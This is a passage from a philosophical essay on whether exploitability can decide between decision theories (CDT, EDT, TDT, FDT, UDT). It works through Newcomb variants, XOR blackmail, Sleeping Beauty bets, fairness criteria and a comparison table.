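A much stronger claim would be that in a single problem, every procedure does worse than some other procedure. This is possible only if the problem has no best policy. Suppose a predictor pays an agent $100 times its probability of pressing a button, but nothing if that probability is exactly 1. An agent that presses with probability 0.99 gets $99, one that presses with probability 0.999 gets $99.90, and so on without end. Satan's apple is another example, since Eve could always have taken one more piece before stopping.

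Both examples rely on a sudden jump in the payoff. Bell and colleagues observe that if payoffs change continuously with the probabilities in an agent's policy, some policy has the highest expected payoff, at least when there are finitely many situations and acts.

### Is it really the same problem?

Skalse discusses several ways to resist the conclusion. One is to call the two-box problem unfair, but it is not obvious what principle would make it unfair, because an agent can win the larger sum and the predictor needn't know which theory the agent follows.

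Another reply is that followers of X and Y face different problems, even when their boxes are identical. Suppose X permits only the transparent box, and each agent knows which theory it follows. A follower of X thinks that if he takes the opaque box, X must permit it, so the box is empty. A follower of Y can take the same box without learning anything about X, and expects to find $2,000. Skalse calls their situations physically and experientially equivalent but not epistemically equivalent, because the agents assign different probabilities.

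If only agents with the same probabilities can be compared, X has no shortfall. But as Weatherson replied to Ahmed, this standard would also rule out many comparisons in Newcomb's problem. Someone who accepts the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument therefore can't easily adopt the standard when a theory they favour does worse.

One can also accept that X earns less but deny that it gives bad advice. X's followers get $1,000 if it recommends the transparent box and would get nothing if it recommended the opaque one. So X recommends the right box. Skalse worries that Y also seems right to recommend the opaque box, which would mean that the rational choice depends on which theory the agent already follows.

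This is less strange for a functional reasoner than for a causal one. If X is FDT, the contents of the opaque box depend on the output of FDT but not on the output of Y, so from the functional point of view the two agents have different options. A causal reasoner can't draw this distinction, because nothing either agent does now will change what is in the box. If it contains $2,000, he thinks both of them should take it. When the predictor builds the problem around CDT, the causal reasoner is in the same position as the traveller who always wants to be in the other city. He wants the opaque box as long as he believes that CDT forbids taking it, and the transparent one as soon as he believes that CDT permits taking the opaque one.

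### Avoiding a shortfall by earning less

A theory can avoid some shortfalls by applying Jeffrey's ratifiability requirement to whole policies. A policy is ratifiable if every act it might select has the highest expected payoff given that policy. Bell and colleagues prove that every problem with continuous payoffs has at least one ratifiable policy.

Suppose X always recommends such a policy, and the predictor fills the boxes according to what a simulated follower of X would do. The policy is then the best response to boxes filled this way, so no other agent can expect to earn more unless it knows something about the simulation's random numbers.

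In Newcomb's problem with a simulated agent, the ratifiable policy is to take both boxes. The simulated follower of X also takes both, so box B is empty and everyone gets $1,000. X has no shortfall, while a TDT agent in the version built around TDT gets $1 million, which is $1,000 less than an agent who takes both boxes would get. It would be perverse to prefer X for having no shortfall, since the TDT agent gets far more money.

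The ten-box problem has no ratifiable policy if the predictor knows the probabilities exactly. Whatever probabilities X recommends, one box is least likely to be chosen and contains the money. A ratifiable policy would have to take that box every time, but then that box would no longer be the least likely. If the predictor instead estimates the probabilities from a limited number of simulations, the payoffs become continuous and a ratifiable policy exists.

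Some learning algorithms end up with ratifiable policies without being designed to. Bell and colleagues study reinforcement learners, programs that learn by trial and error, in environments that respond to the learner's policy as well as to its acts. These learners estimate the reward for each act and increasingly favour the act with the highest estimate. If such a learner settles on a policy, and its estimates become accurate, the policy must be ratifiable. In their version of Newcomb's problem, it can therefore settle only on taking both boxes, which earns 5, although always taking one box would earn 10. In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each option with equal probability. A common type of learner can't settle on that policy, because it nearly always takes the act that currently looks best. Bell and colleagues also simulated learners in a version of rock-paper-scissors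 where a win is worth 1 and a loss −10, and the opponent plays with the learner's own probabilities. The learners kept changing their play, though Bell and colleagues couldn't prove that they must. Always playing rock would have guaranteed a draw. Bell and colleagues report that learners that assign values to whole policies, rather than to acts, usually find the best of the policies they consider.

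### Near-copies

A TDT agent might avoid its shortfall by differing slightly from the simulated one. One of drnickbone's readers imagines TDT-prime, which is the same as TDT except for some irrelevant detail. If TDT-prime can take both boxes without the simulated agent doing the same, it gets $1,001,000.

Another reader tries to explain how this could work. Alice and Bob are TDT programs that differ only in a comment, a line the computer ignores, giving the program's name. The predictor reveals that she simulated Alice. The real Alice sees that the simulated program is identical to her own, so she takes only box B. Bob sees that it isn't identical to his, so he reasons that the simulated program, faced with an exact copy of itself, took one box, and that he is free to take both.

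Programs that treat such a small difference as important might also stop cooperating with each other. If Alice and Bob play the Prisoner's Dilemma, each might decide that the other is a different program and betray it. The reader answers that the difference is symmetrical in that game. Each program faces another that is the same except for its name, so they have equivalent information and should make the same choice. The variant of Newcomb's problem is not symmetrical, because the simulated Alice faces a copy with the same name, while Bob faces one with a different name.

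Other readers were not convinced that a program could recognise the same near-copy as equivalent in one problem and not in the other. But even if it can, the general result holds. The predictor can simulate Bob next time, and then Bob will leave $1,000 behind. She can also withhold the name of the program she simulated. If Bob thinks it might have been his own, he has a good reason to take only box B.

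Something similar happens with ten boxes. Suppose designers randomly label each TDT agent A or B when they build it. Agents labelled A always take box 1, and agents labelled B always take box 2. If the predictor simulates an A, the other nine boxes tie as least likely to be chosen, so the tie-breaking rule puts the money in box 2. If she simulates a B, the money goes in box 1. A real TDT agent therefore wins whenever its label differs from the simulated agent's, which raises its chance of winning from 10% to 50%.

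The predictor can respond in two ways. She can announce which label she simulated, in which case agents with that label can again do no better than 10%. Or she can simulate the whole process from before the agent receives its label. She will then find that TDT agents take box 1 half the time and box 2 half the time, so she will put the money in box 3, which neither group chooses.

### Is the simulation well defined?

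The predictor says that she simulated a TDT agent facing the same problem. If the predictor never lies and the simulated agent heard the same announcement, she must have run an earlier simulation, and another before that, and so on.

The predictor can stop the regress by telling each agent that either she has already simulated a TDT agent or the listener is that simulated agent. This statement is true for both the real and the simulated agent, so she needs only one simulation. But a causal reasoner who knows his own theory can tell from it that he is real, whereas a TDT agent can't. One of drnickbone's readers concludes that TDT agents face a harder problem simply because they are TDT agents.

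The complaint has some merit. If the predictor privately told only the real TDT agent that it was real, the real and simulated agents would have different information. The real agent could then take both boxes without this implying that the simulated agent had done so. This means that the problem depends on what each agent knows about itself, as Skalse's discussion of epistemic equivalence also suggests, but it doesn't show that there is a best decision theory after all.

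An agent also cannot find out what a simulated copy of itself did by running the same simulation, because the copy will try to do the same thing and neither will ever finish. The agent can avoid this by reasoning about the simulated program without running it. Researchers have made this precise using provability logic, which studies what formal systems can prove about proofs. In their framework, if an agent's choice depends only on what it can prove about its problem, each problem determines exactly one choice.

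A version of drnickbone's argument still works in that framework. The predictor gives the second-best outcome to any agent that acts as theory X would act in the problem, and the best outcome to any agent that acts differently. An agent that follows X therefore always gets the second-best outcome, even though the predictor's rule depends only on what the real agent does.

The same researchers proved a more encouraging result about updateless agents of this kind. For every problem that provably rewards agents only for their acts, there are true assumptions that, when added to the agent's reasoning, lead it to the best available outcome. These assumptions can differ from problem to problem, and no single agent does as well as possible in all of them.

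In some cases, X may do badly only because the other agents have longer to think, since they must work out what X does before they choose. This doesn't explain the variant of Newcomb's problem. Telling the TDT agent that causal reasoners take both boxes wouldn't help it if the predictor told the simulated agent the same thing. If both agents then took two boxes, the real TDT agent would get only $1,000.

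"TDT" also names a family of ideas that nobody has turned into a single agreed program, so it is unclear what the predictor should simulate. drnickbone notes that the predictor can remove this ambiguity by publishing the program. Each exact version of TDT then has its own problem in which it does worse than others.

### Earning less is not losing money

The predictor makes no profit from any of these problems because she doesn't charge agents to play. She gives the TDT agent $1 million in the variant of Newcomb's problem and an average of $100,000 in the problem with ten boxes.

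Suppose the predictor charges $150,000 to play with ten boxes. The TDT agent expects to win only $100,000, so it refuses. A causal reasoner pays, takes box 1 and gains $850,000. The TDT agent ends up $850,000 behind the causal reasoner, but the predictor has taken nothing from it. If she lowers the price to $90,000, the TDT agent pays and gains $10,000 on average. It never plays at a price that would make it lose money on average.

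This suggests a more general form of the argument that protected an updateless Beauty from sure losses. Suppose that an agent chooses its policy before any evidence arrives, by ex ante value, and that one available policy is to decline every offer. Declining leaves it with exactly $0, whatever the predictor forecasts. The agent picks a policy with the highest value, so

V(chosen policy) ≥ V(decline everything) = 0.

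If the agent's prior is correct, agents with the chosen policy earn this value on average. No predictor can then take money from the agent on average, however well she knows its procedure.

The argument is simple, but it needs several conditions:

- **Refusing must be free.** It isn't free when a blackmailer sometimes runs her program on people who refuse, or in Bomb, where the agent has to take one of the boxes. In XOR blackmail, the termites are expensive whatever the homeowner does, but refusing adds nothing to that cost, so the argument applies if one counts only the extra losses.
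- **The agent must carry out its policy.** A homeowner who plans to refuse but chooses again by the EDT formula after reading the letter will pay, even with a correct prior.
- **The value of a policy must reflect how it correlates with forecasts.** A causal reasoner who compares policies after the seller has filled her boxes still buys one and loses money on average.
- **A best policy must exist, and the agent must value money evenly.** Satan's apple fails the first of these requirements. An agent that enjoys gambling might also knowingly accept an average loss.
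- **The prior must be correct, including about who makes offers and when.**

The argument applies to averages, not particular occasions, so it is compatible with paying in counterfactual mugging after the coin lands tails. An updateless evidential reasoner keeps his money in XOR blackmail, but the argument doesn't rule out a ten-box problem in which he earns less than someone else, and a predictor could easily build one.

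The requirement of a correct prior is the hardest to meet. Suppose a bookmaker offers a bet that wins $11 if a fair coin lands heads and loses $10 if it lands tails. If he makes the offer after every toss without looking at the coin, accepting gains an average of $0.50 per toss. If he looks first and makes the offer only after tails, always accepting loses an average of $5 per toss. An updateless agent that wrongly assumes he doesn't look will accept and keep losing, as will a causal or evidential agent that makes the same assumption.

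## What is left of exploitability as a test of decision theories

If a predictor can make any theory fall short, a shortfall alone can't refute a theory. Anyone who uses XOR blackmail as an objection to EDT, or Bomb as an objection to FDT, has to explain why that case counts as evidence against the theory when Discrimination doesn't.

### Fair problems

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no theory outperforms all others in every setting. They propose to compare theories only on "fair problems", in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in the problem at hand. This rules out a mind reader who gives $1,000,000 to everyone who follows EDT. It also rules out rewarding or punishing people in one problem for what they do in another, such as fining everyone who would take the $100 in the cosmic-ray case. Newcomb's problem counts as fair, because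 the payoff depends on whether the agent one-boxes and not on how or why. Yudkowsky and Soares have no formal definition of fairness, but they report that they couldn't construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses to a rival.

Daniel Hintze's *Problem Class Dominance in Predictive Dilemmas* (2014) turns this kind of comparison into a ranking. One procedure dominates another if it does well on every problem where the other does well, and also on some where the other does badly. Hintze argues that TDT dominates CDT and EDT, and that UDT dominates TDT. In terms of average earnings V, theory X dominates theory Y on a class of problems C if

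V(X, P) ≥ V(Y, P) for every problem P in C, and V(X, P) > V(Y, P) for at least one.

The ranking depends heavily on C. If C contains both Newcomb's problem and XOR blackmail, neither EDT nor CDT dominates the other. Hintze also measures earnings from the point before the agent enters the problem, so paying in counterfactual mugging counts as doing well.

It is unclear whether a problem built around a simulation of one fixed theory is fair. In both Newcomb's problem with a simulated TDT agent and Skalse's two-box problem, a player's payoff depends only on which boxes it takes. Read literally, the definition of fairness therefore counts both problems as fair, even though TDT or FDT underperforms in them.

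Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a similar case in a footnote, where someone keeps a copy of a functional reasoner and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. They find this intuitively unfair and suggest comparing the functional reasoner's result with the causal reasoner's result in the corresponding game, where the punisher keeps a copy of a causal reasoner. They admit they don't know how to translate problems from one theory to another in general.

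The Newcomb variant is easy to translate. The predictor now simulates an agent who follows the visitor's theory, so a TDT agent gets $1,000,000 and a causal reasoner gets $1,000. When both faced a simulated TDT agent, the TDT agent got $1,000 less than the causal reasoner. But a predictor who simulates the visitor's theory is equivalent to Newcomb's predictor, so the translation removes TDT's shortfall by replacing the problem with one that TDT was designed to solve.

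In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz complains that the definition of fairness is "tailored to FDT". He asks what it means for an outcome to depend only on the agent's behaviour. A causal theorist will say that Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the outcome also depends on what is in the opaque box, which the agent can't control. An evidential theorist will understand "depends" in terms of evidence, and Schwarz thinks EDT will often outperform FDT on that reading. FDT comes out ahead only if "depends" means roughly what functional reasoners take it to mean.

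The word "behaviour" raises a similar difficulty. In the draft that Schwarz refereed, the definition covered the agent's "actual and counterfactual behavior". Counterfactual mugging and Bomb are fair only with this addition, because the predictor in each responds to what the agent would do in a situation that may never arise. A critic can object that the addition assumes part of what FDT is supposed to establish. But XOR blackmail needs it too, since the predictor decides whether to write by predicting how the homeowner would respond. If the definition covered only actual behaviour, Torture and Conitzer's coloured rooms would still be fair, because their results depend only on chance and on what John and Beauty actually do.

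### What the bookmaker knows

Conitzer offers a different reason to take some losses more seriously than others. A bookmaker who already knows the results can take money from anyone, so losing to him proves nothing. Hitchcock described such a scheme against a thirder. On Sunday, Beauty pays 15 for a bet that returns 30 on heads. On Monday, she pays 20 for a bet that returns 30 on tails, which she considers a fair price because she puts the probability of tails at 2/3. She loses 5 whichever way the coin lands.

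The scheme works only if nobody offers her the second bet again on Tuesday. If the coin landed tails and she bought it twice, she would finish 5 ahead. The bookmaker needn't know what day it is, since a colleague could keep him away on Tuesday. Conitzer therefore requires that the whole process that brings Beauty her offers use no information she lacks. Beauty can also protect herself if she knows the scheme. When the second offer arrives, she can infer that it is Monday, lower her credence in tails to 1/2 and refuse to pay 20 for a bet worth 15.

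In the white and black rooms, nobody needs to know more than Beauty does, and she still accepts every bet after hearing the bookmaker's entire plan. Conitzer thinks this is perhaps the strongest sign that she is irrational.

Most of the predictor cases also meet the condition on offers. The seller offers her two boxes to every customer, and Eva can always pay the fee. The captors ask John for a dollar whenever the light is red, which he can see for himself. In these cases, the people in charge use hidden information to fill a box or set a light, but not to choose whom to approach. (Conitzer himself doesn't think his Dutch book carries over to problems where an act is evidence about a brain lesion or a demon's forecast.)

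XOR blackmail fails the condition because the predictor checks for termites before she writes, but this doesn't excuse the homeowner. Knowing the scheme saves the thirder because she treats the offer as evidence. The homeowner also knows the scheme, yet he pays because he treats the letter as evidence. So whether the agent still loses after learning the scheme seems to matter more than whether the other side has extra information.

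An impostor posing as the counterfactual mugger can take $100 from an updateless agent only if the agent doesn't know he is a fraud. The agent would also stop accepting bets from a bookmaker if it knew that he looks at the coin first. Such losses come from missing or mistaken beliefs, and a causal or evidential reasoner with the same beliefs could suffer similar ones.

The agents in counterfactual mugging and Bomb can't attribute their losses to ignorance, because the predictor tells them everything. But they don't lose in every possible outcome, and each expected to benefit from its policy before the evidence arrived. Knowing the scheme doesn't settle whether an agent should count what it would have gained in a situation that didn't arise.

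### How often the problem comes up

Another way to keep the test is to weigh each problem by the probability w(P) of meeting it:

Score(X) = Σ_P w(P) × V(X, P)

With the earlier figures, an evidential reasoner expects $979,000 more than a causal reasoner from Newcomb's problem, and loses an average of $990 in XOR blackmail by being someone who pays. If these were the only two problems, EDT would score higher than CDT unless XOR blackmail were more than about 989 times as common as Newcomb's problem.

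Yudkowsky and Soares observe that a person could outperform both CDT and EDT by following CDT on some days and EDT on others. They offer FDT as a single rule that also outperforms both.

Nobody knows the real weights to give these decision problems. Schwarz thinks that Newcomb's problem practically never arises in a world like ours, whereas situations resembling blackmail and the Prisoner's Dilemma often do. To deal with those situations, he would still build a causal reasoner that cares about other people rather than a functional reasoner. He also notes that a causal reasoner with a vengeful streak rarely gets blackmailed.

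Schwarz's example is a woman who must decide whether to confess when the police have also arrested her clone. If both confess, each gets 5 years, and if both stay silent, each gets 1 year. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets 10 years. Suppose the woman cares equally about both sentences. If her clone stays silent, the two serve 2 years in total if she also stays silent and 10 if she confesses. If her clone confesses, the total is 10 years either way. So even a causal reasoner has no reason to confess. Defenders of FDT object that Schwarz has changed what she wants instead of saying how someone with her original wants should choose. That is fair in a dispute about rational choice, but it needn't matter to an engineer who only wants the agent to do well.

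The weights also depend on which theory people follow. The XOR blackmailer profits from people who would pay, while Newcomb's predictor gives a fortune to nearly every one-boxer. A world of self-interested predictors would therefore contain many more blackmailers than benefactors, and the blackmailers would look for people who pay. So the formula should use w(P | X), the chance of meeting P if one follows X. The theories disagree about whether this chance should reflect only what following X causes or also what it indicates.

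It also isn't obvious whether to count losses per blackmailer or per letter. Against the blackmailer with a computer program, an agent that refuses loses slightly less than one that pays for each blackmailer it meets, but far more for each letter it receives. Schwarz, who judges agents only once they face a choice, would count per letter, which favours paying.

The choice of probabilities can also settle the result in advance. If w comes from the agent's own prior and V is the ex ante value of a policy, the score is exactly what an updateless agent maximises, so a high score isn't independent evidence for updateless reasoning. An engineer who knows more than the agent about the world it will enter can use better weights. But Schwarz warns that even the engineer might not favour FDT, since the world might contain someone who punishes functional reasoners.

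### Would the agent choose its own theory?

One can also ask whether an agent that foresees a problem would want to keep its own theory, which doesn't require choosing weights. Yudkowsky (2010) argues in *Timeless Decision Theory* that causal and evidential reasoners would choose to imitate a timeless reasoner on a large class of problems if they could. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with a causal reasoner who can make two binding commitments. The first, which takes effect before the prediction, makes her take one box in Newcomb's problem. The second makes her give up smoking in the case where smoking doesn't cause cancer. She eagerly accepts the first because it makes her much more likely to win $1,000,000, and rejects the second because it does nothing for her health.

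Evidential reasoners do badly on this test, since the homeowner, John, Mary, Eva and Beauty would all have wanted beforehand to choose differently. Causal reasoners fail it in the seller's game. They also fail it in Newcomb's problem if someone asks them before the prediction, but if asked afterwards, they are content with their theory.

TDT's supporters have held their own theory to a similar standard. *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* explains that FDT and UDT superseded TDT because TDT agents refuse to pay in cases such as counterfactual mugging, where a forward-looking agent would want to pay.

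Yudkowsky and Soares believe that FDT endorses itself in fair problems. A functional reasoner who receives a blackmail letter doesn't want to switch temporarily to CDT, because it thinks that agents who would do so attract more blackmail. But it reaches this conclusion by the same calculation that told it to refuse. This kind of self-approval can be very easy to achieve. For example, an agent that always picks the alphabetically first option will keep its own rule if the options are called "continue" and "switch".

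The restriction to fair problems also matters. If a TDT agent expects to meet the predictor in Discrimination and can switch theories before she checks, it should. This doesn't reveal a fault in TDT's advice about boxes, because any theory that a predictor targets in this way would have to recommend its own replacement.

An agent's values can also make it disagree with its future self. *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* points out that indexical values, which concern what happens to "me", aren't reflectively consistent. Suppose a selfish person knows she will be copied tomorrow. Today she may care equally about both people who will wake up, and so want to bind them to share their money. But tomorrow each will care only about herself and won't want to share. Changing her decision theory wouldn't remove this conflict unless it also changed whom she cared about.

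So a failure of self-endorsement is more informative than a success. It is embarrassing that Beauty prefers on Sunday to refuse, because the same formula later favors accepting. Ahmed would answer that she has different information later, and Joyce allows that it can be rational to want one's later self to act irrationally. They can therefore accept the failure without giving up their theories.

### Can a rational agent expect to lose?

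Joyce's position belongs to an older tradition. Yudkowsky and Soares report that Allan Gibbard and William Harper (1978) and Lewis (1981) argued that Newcomb-like problems unfairly punish rational behaviour. On this view, if a predictor rewards irrationality, irrational people will end up richer, but their wealth is no reason to imitate them.

Yudkowsky and Soares think this is a good explanation of why alphabetical choosers sometimes do well, because we already know that the alphabetical rule gives bad advice elsewhere. But using the explanation on its own against a new theory begs the question, since the two sides disagree about whether one-boxing is irrational. Defenders of FDT likewise can't dismiss Procreation merely by saying that it rewards irrational sons.

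According to Schwarz, even a sure loss need not show that a causal reasoner is irrational. In *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*, two players each receive a box. A fair coin determines whether the boxes each contain $60 or are both empty. A player who opens a full box keeps the money, but each player loses $40 for every empty box that either of them opens. Whatever the other player does, opening one's own box is worth $10 more on average than leaving it shut. Each player can also pay $65 for a bet that returns $140 if the boxes are empty.

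Two causal reasoners both open their boxes and buy the bet, and each loses $5 however the coin lands. Two evidential reasoners who expect to choose alike leave their boxes shut and gain $5 on average from the bet. Schwarz answers that the causal reasoners did worse only because they had worse partners. A causal reasoner paired with an evidential one would have gained $15 on average.

Schwarz then applies this defence to a causal halfer in Sleeping Beauty, whose partner is her other awakening. A reader asked how a rational person could accept a bet on which she would really lose money. Schwarz agreed that she would lose money but maintained that accepting was still rational, because at each awakening she controls only what she does now. The defence seems weaker here than in the two-player game, because Beauty is her own partner and so can't blame the person who chose her partner.

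In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells reject the usual argument for two-boxing because it relies on a principle of causal dominance that they think has counterexamples. They defend two-boxing instead with a principle that connects rational choice with guidance and with maximising actual value. Taking both boxes actually yields $1,000 more, whatever is in the opaque box. By the standard of actual value alone, the homeowner should also keep his $1,000, and the agent in Bomb should take Right.

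*A Trilemma Regarding Newcomblike Problems* takes nearly the opposite view and argues for giving up dominance. It finds nothing absurd in an act that is certain to have bad consequences, if the act belongs to a plan that was advantageous to adopt. On this view, Bomb differs from counterfactual mugging only in having more frightening stakes. This is right about the structure of the two cases, but someone who was unsure about losing $100 may reasonably become more confident that the reasoning is wrong when it also implies that they should choose to burn.

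### Is money a neutral measure?

Caspar Oesterheld, who devised the seller's game with Conitzer, argues in a blog post that there is no agreed measure for comparing decision theories, even on a single problem. Each theory ranks acts by its own kind of expected value, so each does best by its own ranking. He thinks choosing a measure is probably as hard as choosing a decision theory, because it is fairly easy to match each plausible measure with a plausible theory.

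Money may be a neutral measure, since everyone in these problems wants it and anybody can count it, but counting it doesn't tell us which people to include. One defender of FDT proposes to settle XOR blackmail by trying it on 1,000 people, half of whom have termites. Payers would again finish poorer than refusers overall, but richer among the people who receive letters.

The same problem affects an argument against CDT. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine offering the traveller in Death in Damascus a truly random coin for $1. He values survival at $1,000,000, and Death can foresee everything except how the coin lands, so choosing by the coin gives him a 50% chance of surviving. A causal reasoner declines. Whatever probabilities he assigns to Death being in each city, he calculates that one of the cities already offers him at least a 50% chance, though he also believes that Death will be wherever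 he goes. Yudkowsky and Soares call this "wildly irrational", and most people would want the coin. But that judgment rests on how likely the traveller is to survive given that he buys the coin, which is the evidential measure. Schwarz knows of no case where he would agree that CDT, properly spelled out, goes wrong.

Losing money can still count against a theory if its defenders argue for it by citing the money it makes. *EDT and the Ostrich*, a version of Isaacs and Levinstein's paper, uses Torture this way against one-boxers who ask "Why ain'cha rich?"

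Exploitability is least controversial as a test in Conitzer's rooms example. In each of the four worlds, Beauty loses 2 overall if she accepts every bet and breaks even if she refuses every bet, and her choices neither influence the coins nor provide evidence about them. We can therefore see that refusing every bet is the better plan without choosing between kinds of expected value. A defender of the exploited theory can only insist that each bet be judged separately, as Schwarz does with each awakening.

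If exploitability can't settle which decision theory is right, other kinds of argument are available. Schwarz points out that standard decision theories also rest on representation theorems, which derive the rule of maximising expected utility from simpler conditions on preferences. Yudkowsky and Soares say they can adapt one of Joyce's theorems to FDT. Schwarz doubts it, because the theorem requires coherent probabilities, and an agent that supposes a false mathematical claim about its own procedure may no longer have them.

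Some people conclude that there is nothing to settle. *Decision Theory Anti-realism* compares the dispute to an argument about the best programming language rather than one about the structure of benzene. Exploitability may matter even on this view, since a programmer can have good reasons to avoid a language that fails at the job he has in mind. *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* quotes Paul Christiano's suggestion that academic decision theorists and their forum critics disagree partly about what the project of decision theory is. It also quotes a complaint that FDT isn't playing the same game as CDT and EDT, so it is odd to compare them.

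The philosopher Adam Bales defends pluralism, the view that no single decision theory has to be the correct one. *coherent care* describes a related way of reconciling the theories, which it attributes to Daniel Herrmann. On this view, EDT is about which act is best and UDT is about which policy is best, so their answers can differ without contradiction. *coherent care* then argues against this reconciliation. The reconciliation does seem incomplete as practical advice, because the homeowner can accept both answers and still have to decide whether to post the cheque.

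### The cases against the criteria

The table applies the proposed tests to the main cases. Under "Fair?", "would do" means that the problem is fair only if fairness allows payoffs to depend on what the agent would do in other situations. Nobody can measure how often each problem occurs, so the table uses profit as a proxy, because people have a motive to stage a problem that makes money. The last column shows whether an agent who foresaw the case would have preferred to choose by another theory.

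| Case | Reasoner at risk | Fair? | Do the offers use only what the agent knows? | Can someone profit by staging it? | Would the agent have preferred another theory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR blackmail | Evidential | Would do | No | Yes | Yes |
| Torture | Evidential | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Baseball bets | Evidential | Yes | Yes | Only if she must bet | Yes |
| Newcomb Coin Toss | Evidential | Yes | Yes | Only if she must play | Yes |
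| White and black rooms | Evidential | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seller's two boxes | Causal | Causal theorists can object | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Newcomb's problem | Causal | Causal theorists object | Yes | No | Only before the prediction |
| Counterfactual mugging | Updateless, functional | Would do | Yes | No | No |
| Impostor mugger | Updateless, functional | Only if the agent's beliefs are accurate | No | Yes | No, if its estimates are right |
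| Bomb | Functional | Would do | Yes | No | No |
| Procreation | Functional | Disputed | No offer | No | No |
| Newcomb's problem with a simulated TDT agent | TDT | By the letter, yes | Yes | No | No |
| Discrimination | Whichever theory the predictor targets | No | Yes | No | Yes |
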